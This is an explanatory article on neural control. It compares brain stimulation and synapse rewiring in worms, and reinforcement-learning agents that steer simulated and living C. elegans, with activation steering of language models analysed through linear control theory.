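# Neural control methods from neuroscience as a model for steering artificial neural networks

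## What it means to control a neural network, living or artificial

Neural control is the steering of a nervous system toward a chosen pattern of activity or a chosen behaviour. Neuroscientists and doctors do this in two ways. One is to stimulate an existing circuit with an electric current or a pulse of light, without changing its wiring, as in deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. The other is to change the wiring by cutting connections, adding them or altering their strength. Kim and Shlizerman's *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Neural Control* (2020), a study of a simulated worm, calls the first method *neuromodulation control* and the second *connectome control*, after the connectome, the map of connections in a nervous system.

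Artificial neural networks, the programs behind chat assistants and many robots, also consist of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Training sets those strengths, and nobody specifies in advance what any one unit should do. Developers shape a network's behavior mostly from outside, by choosing the training data, rewarding some answers over others, and writing instructions. In recent years researchers have also begun to change the numbers a trained model computes while it runs, which looks much like stimulating a brain. Could the methods that steer brains also steer the internals of a trained AI system reliably enough to help keep it safe?

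Both fields take the word "control" from control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to choose inputs to a changing system so that its output follows a desired path or ends in a desired state. In *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, Liu and Barabási (2015) list what a designer needs for this: an accurate wiring diagram, a description of how the parts act on one another, and precise values for the system's parameters. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. When they wrote, maps of the interactions between proteins in human cells covered less than a fifth of the possible ones. The developer of an artificial network has all three, including the exact strength of every connection. This probably makes a language model much easier to control than a worm in some respects, but full knowledge of a system does not guarantee control over it, even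 when the system has only two units.

### One linear system

A system's *state* is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a brain, the list might hold the activity of each region. The simplest useful model of how a state changes is

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t).$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state at step $t$. The matrix $A$ holds the connection strengths. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is how strongly unit $j$ acts on unit $i$ one step later. The *control input* $u(t)$ is what the controller adds from outside, and $B$ specifies which units receive it. Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, use this equation for power grids and social networks, and Tang and Bassett (2017), in *Control of Dynamics in Brain Networks*, use it for brains.

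Now take two units, with the input going into unit 1:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each unit keeps half its activity from one step to the next. Unit 1 also sends 0.4 times its activity to unit 2, and unit 2 sends nothing back. Suppose both units start at 0 and the goal is to reach the state (0, 1) in two steps, with unit 1 at 0 and unit 2 at 1. The first input sets unit 1 to $u(0)$. One step later, unit 2 receives $0.4\,u(0)$, which must equal 1, so $u(0) = 2.5$. Unit 1 still has half its activity, 1.25, which a second input of −1.25 cancels.

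A system is *controllable* if some sequence of inputs can move it from any state to any other. In the example, an input first lands on $B = (1, 0)$, and a step later it has spread to $AB = (0.5, 0.4)$. Every state reachable in two steps is a mixture of these two vectors. Because they point in different directions, their mixtures fill the plane, and the system is controllable. If the input goes into unit 2 instead, $B$ is $(0, 1)$ and $AB$ is $(0, 0.5)$. Both lie on unit 2's axis, so no input, however large, ever affects unit 1. A system of $n$ units is controllable exactly when the columns of $B, AB, A^2B, \dots, A^{n-1}B$ span the whole $n$-dimensional space.

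### Controllable in theory, out of reach in practice

That test shows whether control is possible, but not how much input it requires. Control theorists usually measure this as *energy*, the sum of the squared inputs, which here is $2.5^2 + 1.25^2$, or about 7.8. If the link from unit 1 to unit 2 is weakened from 0.4 to 0.04, the system still passes the test, since $B$ and $AB$ still point in different directions. But the inputs must now be 25 and −12.5, and the energy is about 781, a hundred times as much. Real inputs have limits. Too much current damages tissue, and *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) points to evidence that large changes to a language model's internals degrade its performance.

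The cheapest way to reach a target $x_f$ from rest in $T$ steps has a general formula. Its energy is $x_f^\top W^{-1} x_f$, where

$$W = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} A^{\tau} B B^{\top} (A^{\top})^{\tau}$$

is the *controllability Gramian*, a matrix that records how far inputs of a given size can push the system in each direction. A very small eigenvalue of $W$ marks a direction in which the system barely moves. More time makes things easier. With three steps in place of two, the best inputs in the example are about 1.36, 1.14 and −0.91, and the energy drops to about 4.0. Karrer, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A practical guide to methodological considerations*, found the same tendency in models of human brain networks.

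Increasing a network's size, by contrast, can greatly increase the energy needed to control it. Pasqualetti and colleagues consider a chain in which each unit passes half its activity to the next and the controller has access only to the first. A chain of any length is controllable, but the energy needed to reach the hardest target state is $4^{n-1}$ for $n$ units, which is 4 for two units and 262,144 for ten. They also prove that in stable networks with symmetric connections, the worst-case energy rises exponentially with network size if the number of control points stays fixed. Some networks avoid this exponential rise when the number of control points grows in proportion to the network.

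These numbers justify a stricter standard, called *practical controllability*. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) proposes that a network counts as controllable only if the condition number of its Gramian, roughly how much harder it is to push the network in its hardest direction than in its easiest, stays under a limit. Measurement error and the precision the task requires determine that limit. More exact arithmetic let only a few of the failing networks meet the standard.

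According to Karrer and colleagues, earlier work found that brain networks are controllable from any single region, but with a smallest eigenvalue so small that it is difficult to compute. The model's controllability from one region is therefore rather weak support for putting an electrode there.

### Setpoints, costs and feedback

A system that can reach a state cannot always stay there. In the example, unit 2 falls from 1 to 0.5 one step after the inputs stop. Many practical controllers have to hold a measured quantity at a chosen value, called the *setpoint*. A constant input of 0.625 can hold unit 2 at 1, but only if unit 1 stays at 1.25, because unit 2 decays without a steady signal from unit 1. The system can pass through (0, 1), but no input can hold it there.

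When a target is expensive, a designer may settle for getting near it cheaply. *Optimal control* makes the trade explicit: it chooses the inputs that minimise a stated cost. The usual choice is a quadratic cost,

$$J = \sum_t \left( \|x(t) - x^*\|^2 + \rho\,\|u(t)\|^2 \right),$$

which adds the squared distance from the target $x^*$ to the squared size of the input. The number $\rho$ sets the price of input. Designers can also weight some units more heavily than others, or count the distance only at the end. Count it only after the second step in the example, and set $\rho$ to 0.1. With the original coupling of 0.4, the best inputs are about 1.41 and −0.64, and they bring unit 2 to 0.57, a little over half way. With the coupling at 0.04, the best inputs are 0.32 and −0.15, and unit 2 gets to 0.013. Both answers are optimal. In the weakly coupled system the optimum is to do almost nothing,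 so "optimal" on its own is no sign that a controller achieves its purpose.

All the inputs so far were *open loop*, meaning the controller computed them beforehand and applied them regardless of what happened. A *closed-loop* controller measures the system as it runs and adjusts the input. Suppose a disturbance after the first input leaves unit 1 at 2.9 instead of the planned 2.5. The open-loop controller still applies −1.25, and the system ends at (0.2, 1.16). A closed-loop controller measures 2.9, applies −1.45, and ends at (0, 1.16). This corrects unit 1 immediately, but unit 2 takes longer because the input reaches it only through unit 1. Liu and Barabási's example of feedback is the governor on James Watt's steam engine, in which spinning balls swing outward as the engine speeds up, releasing steam and slowing the engine.

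Neither brains nor language models are linear, so the standard approach is to use the linear equation as an approximation near one state or along one path. A stick balanced on a palm moves nonlinearly, but its motion is nearly linear close to upright, and the linear version passes the controllability test. A rocket has no resting point to linearise around, and it grows lighter as it burns fuel. Engineers instead linearise it along its planned flight, which makes $A$ change over time. Karrer and colleagues acknowledge that their brain model assumes linear dynamics, fixed connections and no noise, and that the assumption of linearity is inaccurate for most neural processes over longer periods.

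### Two meanings of "neuromodulation"

In medicine, neuromodulation is a treatment. The International Neuromodulation Society's *10 Things to Know About Neuromodulation & the INS* defines it as altering nerve activity through the "targeted delivery of a stimulus", electrical or chemical, to particular sites in the body. The term "neuromodulation control" is based on this medical sense.

In basic neuroscience, "neuromodulation" refers to something nervous systems do to themselves. Neurons and glands release dopamine, serotonin, small proteins called neuropeptides and other substances that change how strongly circuits respond. *Neuromodulation of neuronal circuits* (2012), a review, describes how these chemicals alter the firing properties of neurons and the effective strength of their connections, often changing a circuit's output greatly. It treats the wiring diagram as only a "minimal structure",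 which the chemical environment turns into a working circuit.

A small circuit in the crab *Cancer borealis* drives a regular rhythm of about one cycle per second in part of the animal's stomach, and biologists know its neurons and their connections. In *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output*, Schneider, Cronin and colleagues (2024) cut the nerve that carries modulating chemicals to the circuit. This leaves the circuit's own wiring intact but greatly slows the rhythm or breaks it up. Different neuropeptides then produce different versions of the rhythm. One, proctolin, restores a nearly normal pattern, while another makes a particular neuron fire much faster.

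In the linear equation, an electrode supplies $u$. A modulating chemical mostly changes the entries of $A$, without adding or removing a connection. Such a chemical might lower the coupling from 0.4 to 0.04, a change that multiplied the energy by a hundred. The distinction is not exact. A pump that delivers a drug to the spine fits the medical definition but works by changing how circuits respond, and Kim and Shlizerman's artificial inputs imitate currents that neuropeptides produce.

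### Layers, activations and steering vectors

Most large language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network then processes each token's list separately. The layer adds the results of both to the list it received. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to choose the next token. Training sets the model's connection strengths, called *weights*, which then stay the same for every prompt. The lists of numbers are called *activations*, and the model computes them anew for each prompt.

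*Activation steering* changes the activations and leaves the weights alone. Skifstad and colleagues write it in a form very close to the equation above,

$$z_{k+1} = \phi_k(z_k) + u_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the final token's list of activations at layer $k$, $\phi_k$ is everything that layer does, and $u_k$ is what the controller adds. Depth takes the place of time.

What to add is usually a *steering vector*, a direction in the space of activations that goes with some concept or behaviour. The common recipe is a subtraction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) credits it to Turner, Panickssery and their colleagues and calls it contrastive activation addition, or "difference in means" steering. A recent application, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), had a model read transcripts of people with aphasia,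 a loss of language after brain damage, and transcripts of a control group. For each group it averaged the activations after a given layer, and then subtracted one average from the other:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{aphasia}} - \bar{h}_{\text{control}}.$$

Each $\bar{h}$ is one group's average activation, taken first over the tokens of each transcript and then over the group's transcripts. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model processes and generates text pushes its output toward aphasic speech. Removing the part of the activations that lies along $v$ is a form of *ablation*, the silencing of a component.

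The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups have in common and keeps whatever differs, including differences nobody wanted. If the patients' transcripts also happened to be about different topics, the vector would carry some of that difference too. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* acknowledges that why the method works is not settled. The leading idea, the linear representation hypothesis, is that networks store many concepts as directions, so that moving along a direction means more or less of the concept.

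A controller can also use a steering vector to measure a concept's strength at a given layer, which is the length of the activations' projection onto the vector's direction. Suppose the setpoint is 5 and the current strength is 3. A closed-loop controller adds 2, and on another prompt, where the strength is already 6, it subtracts 1. An open-loop controller that always adds 2 would raise the strength on the second prompt to 8. Later methods build on this with standard engineering controllers such as the PID controller, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) adapts to language models.

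Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested how well a linear approximation describes a transformer, using GPT-2, a family of small models from 2019. For each prompt they held the earlier tokens fixed, approximated each layer's effect on the last token by a matrix, and compressed the result to 32 dimensions. They then used it to predict how much a small push at each layer would shift the final output. The predicted and actual rankings of layers had a mean correlation of 0.995 in GPT-2-large, against 0.77 in the smallest model. They also used the approximation to calculate how to spread a push over the layers with the least energy, by the same reasoning as in the two-unit example. Pushing equally at every layer often took two to five times as much energy, and pushing only at the last layer frequently took about ten times as much.

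This is good evidence that the equation can guide steering for small changes around a given prompt. But the evidence comes from only three sizes of one old model family, so it doesn't show whether the fit keeps improving in today's far larger systems. A matrix for one prompt also may not work for another.

### How the two kinds of control carry over

In the proposed comparison, stimulation corresponds to activation steering, since both add an input to a network without changing its connections. Rewiring corresponds to changing a model's weights or architecture.

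| In the equation | In a nervous system | In a transformer |
|---|---|---|
| State $x$ | Activity of neurons or regions | Activations at one layer |
| Step $t$ | Time | Depth, layer by layer |
| Input $u$ | Current or light | Steering vector |
| Entry points $B$ | The neurons that receive the stimulus | The layers and tokens that receive the vector |
| Coupling $A$ | Connections and their present strength | A layer's effect on small changes in activations |

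The last row needs some care. In a nonlinear network $A$ depends on the state as well as the weights, so a large enough steering vector changes how the model's layers respond, and therefore the effective coupling, somewhat as the crab's neuropeptides do. Adding the same vector at the same layer to every token of every prompt is also arithmetically identical to adding a constant term to that layer, which is a parameter change. In practice, steering differs because an operator can switch it off or make it depend on a measurement.

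For a language model, the aim is to control the output rather than to reach an arbitrary pattern of activations, so *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) defines controllability on outputs. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if, for every starting prompt and every output in the set, some sequence of inputs produces that output. The inputs can be prompts, fine-tuning (further training that adjusts the weights) or steering vectors. The method samples the model's outputs without examining its internals. For an output with ten categories, 104 samples from one starting prompt are enough to find, with 95% confidence, every category that occurs at least 5% of the time. The method ignores rarer outputs, a practical limit similar to a ceiling on energy. In the experiments, which mainly used prompting, language and image models were seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks,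 and the results varied considerably with the model and the task.

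## A simulated worm steered by stimulation and by new connections

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long. It has roughly 300 neurons, the same ones in every worm, and biologists have mapped the several thousand connections between them. Kim and Shlizerman point out that even with this map, the effects of removing parts of the wiring are hard to predict without watching the neurons' activity and the animal's behaviour. So they used a learning program to find ways of controlling the worm by trial and error, on a computer model of its nervous system, muscles and body that shows how a change to a neuron alters the worm's path.

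The target behaviour was *chemotaxis*, movement toward or away from a chemical. It starts with AWC, a pair of odour-sensing neurons, one on the left and one on the right. AWC's activity falls when an odour gets stronger and rises when the odour fades. AWC sends signals to several *interneurons*, which relay them onward. The three that matter here are AIA, AIY and AIB, which also come in left and right pairs, so AIAL is the left AIA neuron. In each run, the simulated worm starts on the right, crawling forward, with the odour on the left.

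### Deep Q-learning

The learning program, or *agent*, is an artificial neural network separate from the worm's simulated one. At each step it receives a description of the situation (the state), picks an action and gets a reward. For each available action, the agent estimates a *q-value*, the total reward expected from taking that action now and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. It usually picks the action with the highest q-value but occasionally tries one at random, which can reveal a better choice.

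After each action the agent corrects its estimate. It compares the old q-value with

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward it just received, $s'$ is the new state, $a'$ runs over the actions available there, and $\gamma$ is the discount on the future. Say the agent valued an action at 0.8. The action earned 0.2, the best q-value in the next state is 1.0, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The comparison value is 1.1, so the estimate was 0.3 too low, and training nudges the network to raise it.

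A small problem would need only a table of q-values. *Deep* Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network because there are too many possible states to list. To keep learning stable, the agent trains on past experiences drawn at random from a memory and computes the comparison value with an older copy of its network. That copy is updated only periodically, because otherwise each correction would also change the value the network is being corrected toward.

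Deep Q-learning does well on *grid worlds*, test problems in which an agent moves up, down, left or right across a board toward a reward. Kim and Shlizerman recast both kinds of neural control as grid worlds, so the agent always chooses from a very short list of actions.

### A current into AIA and AIY

For stimulation, the agent controls a current into the AIA and AIY interneurons. The current stands in for the effect of neuropeptides that AWC releases. The state has four numbers,

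$$S_t = [\,d_x,\; d_y,\; I^s,\; I^c\,].$$

The first two give the worm's position relative to its target, the centre of the odour. $I^s$ is the signal the odour produces in AWC, and $I^c$ is the current the agent is applying. The three actions are to lower the current by a small fixed amount, leave it unchanged, or raise it by the same amount. The control is closed loop because each adjustment depends on where the worm is.

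At each step before the last, the reward is $-\tanh(\alpha\,\Delta d)$, where $\Delta d$ is the change in the worm's distance from the target. Moving closer makes $\Delta d$ negative and the reward positive. The tanh function keeps the reward between −1 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the reward changes with $\Delta d$. At the last step, the reward instead depends on the odour signal at the worm's final position.

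The current makes the simulated worm turn and head for the centre of the odour instead of crawling past and away. The agent held the current near 0.3 nanoamperes for most of the run but let it dip at about ten seconds, when the worm reached a steep part of the odour gradient. Experiments on real worms suggest that neuropeptide currents adapt in a similar way. Kim and Shlizerman find the match surprising because they had constrained the current only by an upper and a lower limit.

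The match is suggestive, but the agent had information that a real worm lacks. The agent's state includes the direction and distance of the odour's centre, while a worm has to work out where to go from what it smells along the way. The two could therefore produce similar currents for different reasons.

### Adding connections to the circuit

For rewiring, the agent edits the connectome, with the current from the first experiment still in place. It goes through a list of all the neuron pairs in the circuit and can insert a connection, delete one or make no change at each pair. The state records the changes so far, the agent's place in the list, how many insertions remain, and how close the remaining insertions are to outnumbering the remaining pairs. A valid step brings a reward of 0.04, and a step that breaks the insertion budget brings a penalty of 0.75. At the end of the list, the simulation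 scores the finished circuit on the worm's behaviour. The new circuit then runs without the agent.

The small rewards are there to steer the agent through a very large search. A circuit of 16 neurons has $16 \times 15 / 2 = 120$ pairs. The number of ways to choose eight of them is

$$\binom{120}{8} \approx 840 \text{ billion}.$$

At one simulated worm per second, trying them all would take about 27,000 years. Four insertions allow 8.2 million circuits, which would take about three months, and two allow 7,140, which would take two hours. The agent is therefore hardly necessary for two insertions, and the reason to use learning is the larger searches.

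The first rewiring task was to turn attraction into repulsion by adding *gap junctions*, electrical synapses that let current pass directly from one neuron to another. With two insertions, the agent found working circuits throughout its training. One joined AWCL to AWCR and AWCR to AIAL, and Kim and Shlizerman cite evidence from living worms that this configuration switches attraction to repulsion. With four insertions, the agent found fewer working circuits. Many still joined AWC to AIA, but others used connections that nobody had studied.

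The reward measured repulsion indirectly, by giving higher scores to paths that curved more sharply. This is a reasonable stand-in when the worm starts out attracted to an odour, but a worm that turned sharply for an unrelated reason would also score well.

In the second task, removing the neuron AIA stopped the simulated worm from approaching the odour, as it does in real worms. The agent then had to restore attraction by adding connections. One solution with two new connections linked AWCL to AIBL and to AWCR. The link from AWC to AIB bypasses the missing neuron, and many of the solutions with four new connections also included it. Some of those scored higher than any solution with two, possibly because AIA has so many connections that two new ones can't replace them all.

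Both two-insertion results agree with experiments on real worms, which supports the simulation as a model of these particular neurons. The agreement is weaker evidence that the agent can predict a rewiring nobody has tried, because the agent produced many successful circuits, which made a match more likely, and the ones that matched were already in the literature. The unfamiliar four-insertion circuits would be a better test of that ability.

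### Engineered synapses in living worms

Rabinowitch, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2014), in *Rewiring neural circuits by the insertion of ectopic electrical synapses*, showed how to add a connection between neurons in a living worm. A chemical synapse contains hundreds of proteins, but an electrical synapse, or gap junction, can form from one kind of protein. Vertebrates build gap junctions from connexins and invertebrates build them from innexins, and the two families apparently don't fit together. The team therefore gave chosen worm neurons the gene for a mouse connexin, Cx36. Where two of these neurons touch, their connexins can join to form a channel, and they should not join with the worm's own innexins.

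They began with two salt-sensing neurons. ASEL responds when salt rises and ASER when it falls. When the salt concentration dropped from 40 millimolar to zero, only ASER became active in normal worms. In worms with Cx36 in both neurons, both became active. Putting Cx36 in just one of them made no significant difference, which is good evidence that the new junction caused the effect. The engineered worms were also significantly worse at finding salt, in a test that released about 200 worms at the centre of a plate and let them wander for an hour. The measure was the *chemotaxis index*,

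$$\frac{N_{\text{attractant}} - N_{\text{control}}}{N_{\text{attractant}} + N_{\text{control}}},$$

which compares the number of worms near the attractant with the number near a control spot. It is 1 if all the counted worms choose the attractant and 0 if they split evenly.

The other experiment joined AWC to AIY, which AWC normally inhibits. The smell of benzaldehyde usually lowers AWC's activity and raises AIY's. With the new junction, activity fell in both, so the connection had changed from negative to positive. In plates of 20 worms each, the animals lost their response to the smell. *Designer synapses edit brain circuits in living animals* (Makin, 2026) describes the 2014 result as a flip from attraction to avoidance, but Rabinowitch and colleagues write that the rewiring "abolished" the response.

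Earlier work had found that worms without any AIY neurons can still follow odours, so a working AIY with the wrong connection was apparently worse for the worm than no AIY at all. AWC's own response weakened as current leaked through the junction, which may explain part of the damage.

*Synthetic rewiring of damaged neural circuits* (2021), from Fred Hutch, the Seattle cancer centre where Jihong Bai's laboratory did much of the work, describes the repair experiment. Bai, Rabinowitch and their colleagues killed the AIA neurons and gave connexin to the AWC and AIB neurons. The worms could follow odours again, even better than normal worms. But connexin in AWC alone or AIB alone also restored the behaviour, although the planned bypass needed it in both. The connexin had joined each neuron to its twin on the other side of the body, which amplified the weak signal still getting through.

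The agent repaired the simulated worm with two insertions, the AWC–AIB bypass and a link between the two AWC neurons. Kim and Shlizerman credit the bypass, but linking the AWC neurons was enough in living worms, which casts some doubt on that explanation.

Fred Hutch's *How to reroute a broken neural circuit* (2021) gives two limits of the method. The neurons must be very close together, and current flows through the junction in both directions. A simulation can add a connection between any two neurons on its list, so some of the circuits an agent finds may be impossible to build this way.

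Other groups have since used Cx36 to test what a particular connection does. *AFD Thermosensory Neurons Mediate Tactile-Dependent Locomotion Modulation in C. elegans* studied mutant worms that barely adjusted their speed in response to touch. The suspected cause was the loss of electrical synapses between the neurons AFD and AIB. Adding a Cx36 junction between the two neurons raised the adjustment from 15% to 31%.

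The twin-to-twin coupling that helped the damaged worms would be a serious problem in a mammal, because a mouse brain has many neurons of each type and Cx36 would join them to one another. Ransey, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term editing of brain circuits using an engineered electrical synapse*, solved this with a pair of connexins from a fish, the white perch. They altered the two proteins so that each would dock with the other but not with itself or with the main connexins in mammalian brains. In a docking test that counts the cells that pick up a fluorescent label from neighbouring cells, the new pair scored 35.7%, Cx36 with itself scored 15.2%, and each new protein with itself scored about 1%. However, one of the two proteins still formed junctions with itself in frog egg cells.

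Ransey and colleagues then put one protein into excitatory neurons in the front of the mouse brain and the other into a type of inhibitory neuron there. They compared 11 of these mice with 14 that had only one of the proteins. Two brain rhythms linked to the two cell types became more closely coupled in the mice with both, by about one standard deviation. Makin reports that the team also connected two distant brain regions, and that those mice adapted less to stress when suspended by the tail in a test. The new synapses might also affect nearby chemical synapses, so it's hard to be sure the electrical link alone explains the changes in behaviour.

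### Circuits that serve only one behaviour

Kim and Shlizerman also had the agent build the AWC circuit from scratch. They set the number of connections to match the real circuit and rewarded the agent only for attraction to the odour. In one version, the agent had to find both the chemical and the electrical connections. In two others, it had to find only one kind, and the other was kept as it is in the worm.

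The agent succeeded each time, but its circuits were generally unlike the real one. When the researchers averaged its ten best circuits, the connections were spread over the neurons differently than in the real circuit, although some hubs reappeared, such as the ASI neurons among the electrical connections. The circuits were closer to the real one when the agent chose both kinds of connection.

They suggest this is because the agent optimised its circuits for a single behaviour, while the real circuit has to serve several. AWC, for example, also responds to temperature. The agent's circuit only has to follow one odour, so the reward doesn't penalise the agent for leaving out connections that other behaviours need.

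This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. If many circuits can produce attraction, a search will probably find one that differs from the worm's, whether or not the worm's circuit has other functions. Kim and Shlizerman leave the question open. One could test the idea by rewarding the agent for two or three behaviours at once and checking whether its circuits become more like the worm's.

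A study of real worms gives more direct evidence that rewiring for one behaviour can damage another. Pechuk, Goldman and colleagues (2022), in *Reprogramming the topology of the nociceptive circuit in C. elegans*, studied the circuit that makes worms avoid harmful substances. The two sexes have the same neurons in this circuit but wire them differently and react differently to the same threat. The team trained network models to reproduce both reactions, used the models to predict small rewirings that would swap them, and then made those changes in real worms. The behaviour flipped as predicted, but the rewired males were worse at finding mates when something harmful was nearby. The simulated chemotaxis circuits have not had their predictions tested in real worms in this way.

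A new connection can also take away the ability to learn. Worms raised with food at a certain temperature later seek that temperature out, partly because of changes at the synapse between the neurons AFD and AIY. Ransey and colleagues placed an engineered junction between the two neurons that bypassed those changes, and the worms always headed for warmth. If the goal was to make the worms seek warmth, the edit succeeded completely, and only a test of whether they could still learn to prefer the cold would reveal the lost ability.

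Whether a connection helps can depend on the state of the rest of the circuit. Joining the two AWC neurons rescued worms that had lost AIA. In the 2014 experiments, Cx36 in AWC alone left otherwise intact worms partly unable to follow benzaldehyde, and Rabinowitch and colleagues think the likely reason is that it joined the same two neurons. (Another possibility is that small amounts of Cx36 got into other cells.)

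Rewiring can also have narrower effects. Young worms that face starvation or heat can enter a hardy stage called *dauer*. Choe, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, found extra gap junctions in the dauer's avoidance circuit. Dauers back away from a threat for about one body bend, and adults for about two. When the team used Cx36 to give adults a dauer junction between the neurons AVB and AVD, the adults' retreats became as short as a dauer's. A junction between ASH and AVD also shortened them, but one between ASH and AVA, which is not specific to dauers, made no difference. In natural dauers, the full set of changes barely affects whether the worm retreats. That selectivity is encouraging, but it evolved over a long time, under selection on everything a worm has to do.

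*Inserting new synaptic connections into damaged neural circuits* (Rabinowitch, 2022) lists the effect of inserted synapses on other behaviours among the questions still to answer. Protecting those behaviours is difficult in practice for an agent like Kim and Shlizerman's, because each one needs its own simulation and its own term in the reward. If the designers leave a behaviour out, the agent can disrupt it without losing reward.

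### No guarantee of stability or optimality

Classical optimal control can offer guarantees that deep Q-learning can't. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the standard solution is the *linear quadratic regulator*, or LQR. It measures the state and applies an input proportional to it, $u = -Kx$, with a gain $K$ that the designer calculates in advance. If the system is controllable and the cost includes every unit, this controller is guaranteed to be optimal and *stable*, meaning that the state returns to its target after a disturbance.

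For example, a single unit whose activity grows by a fifth at every step without input follows $x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$. The designer wants the feedback that minimizes the sum of $x^2 + u^2$ over all future steps, and can calculate before applying any input that the best gain is about 0.79, so $u(t) = -0.79\,x(t)$. Each step then leaves only 0.41 of the previous activity, and the activity decays to zero instead of growing without limit.

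Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to converge to the correct q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its corrections shrink at a suitable rate. That proof doesn't apply when a neural network replaces the table. Kim and Shlizerman say that grid-world problems generally lead to good policies, which is a fair summary of experience but not a proof about the worm. Their agent found a current that works, but a smaller one might work too. The reward also stops at the end of the run, so training doesn't require the worm to stay near the odour afterwards.

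The LQR's guarantees apply to a real system only as far as the equation describes it. Kim and Shlizerman acknowledge that model-based methods can guarantee observability (that measurements are enough to work out the state), controllability and stability. But they object that for many circuits no such model exists, and researchers have only recordings of some neurons. Even with a good model, it is hard to write "turn toward the odour" as a quadratic cost on neural activity, whereas a reward can score the worm's path directly. Kim and Shlizerman also cite earlier work in which deep reinforcement learning matched or outperformed model-based control on simulated groups of rhythmically firing neurons.

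Their own agent still needed a model of the worm. Its algorithm does not use the worm's equations, but the agent trained entirely in a simulation built from them, so it could learn any errors in the simulation. Training on living worms, as later researchers did with light, avoids that problem but allows far fewer trials. In either setting, researchers rely on the reward instead of a proof, so it is important to define the reward well. Kim and Shlizerman note that earlier work succeeded in suppressing epileptic seizures with reinforcement learning, but that the results were sensitive to how the researchers defined the state and the reward.

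## A living worm guided by a learning algorithm and light

Kim and Shlizerman's agent steered a simulated worm, but Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan (2024) worked with live *C. elegans* in *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*. Their agent follows one worm through a camera and switches a light on or off. The light acts on neurons that the team made light-sensitive through *optogenetics*, which adds genes for light-sensitive proteins to chosen cells. The agent's task is to steer the worm to an unmarked point in the dish that the experimenters pick.

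### One turn of the loop

The worm crawls on an agar plate inside a ring of filter paper four centimetres across. The team soaked the paper in copper chloride, which worms avoid, to keep the animal inside.

The camera takes three pictures a second, and software reduces each one to six numbers. Two give the worm's position relative to the target. The other four are the sines and cosines of two angles, the body's direction and the head's direction relative to the body. The agent receives the numbers from the last 15 pictures, which cover five seconds of movement, so its input is $6 \times 15 = 90$ numbers. A single picture shows where the worm is and how it is bent, but it takes several to show whether the worm is crawling forwards or backwards.

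Every third of a second, the agent uses these numbers to decide whether the light should be on or off. Some worms carry channelrhodopsin, a channel that activates a neuron in blue light, while others carry archaerhodopsin, a pump that silences a neuron in green light. The camera records the worm's response for the agent's next decision.

The reward for a decision at frame $t$ is the progress the worm makes over the next five seconds,

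$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+15},$$

where $d_t$ is its distance from the target. Within about 0.6 millimetres of the target the agent gets a fixed reward instead, so it pays to keep the worm there.

The learning method, *soft actor–critic*, uses two networks. The critic learns q-values, much as in deep Q-learning, and the actor turns them into a probability of switching the light on. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness, weighted by a number $\alpha$, which stops the actor from strongly preferring one action on slight evidence. With two actions, the ideal actor follows

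$$P(\text{on}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_{\text{on}} - q_{\text{off}})/\alpha}}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 1 and the q-value for "on" is 0.1 higher than the q-value for "off", the probability of "on" is 0.525. In the tests on worms, the light goes on whenever this probability is at least 0.5.

### Five hours of random flashes

Reinforcement learning usually needs much more training data than worms can supply. Agents can need thousands of hours of play to learn Atari video games, for example. Li and colleagues judged that no existing simulation of *C. elegans* was good enough to generate the data, so they trained their agents *offline*, on recordings they had made beforehand.

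For each genetic line, the researchers recorded 15 worms for 20 minutes each, or five hours in total. Every second, a computer had a 10% chance of switching the light on for one second, whatever the worm was doing, which gives about 1,800 flashes per line. The random timing separates the effect of the light from the worm's own habits. If the light had come on only when worms were already turning, an agent could not have learned whether light causes turns.

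The recordings contain no targets, so during training the program moved and rotated each snippet at random around a virtual dish with the target at its centre. The agent could then learn from one flash about approaching from any side. This works because a bare agar plate is much the same in every direction.

An agent trained offline may later encounter situations that were rare in its recordings. Flashes in these recordings were so sparse that fewer than 1% of five-second stretches would contain three or more seconds of light, but the trained agent for the first genetic line kept the light on 46% of the time. The recordings therefore provided little evidence about how worms respond to that much light, and only tests on live worms could show whether the agent's estimates were still accurate.

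Researchers can collect more data by stimulating many worms at once. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built an instrument that tracks the worms and aims light at the head or tail of each (*A high-throughput method to deliver targeted optogenetic stimulation to moving C. elegans*). They used it to study how worms respond to touch, and measured responses to more than 43,000 stimuli.

### Agents that vote

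A single agent's performance could drop suddenly during training. In a video game, a programmer can catch such drops by running test games during training, but equivalent tests on worms would have required many times more data than the training itself. Li and colleagues tried a penalty on large weights and *dropout*, which switches off random units during training, but neither of these standard remedies helped noticeably.

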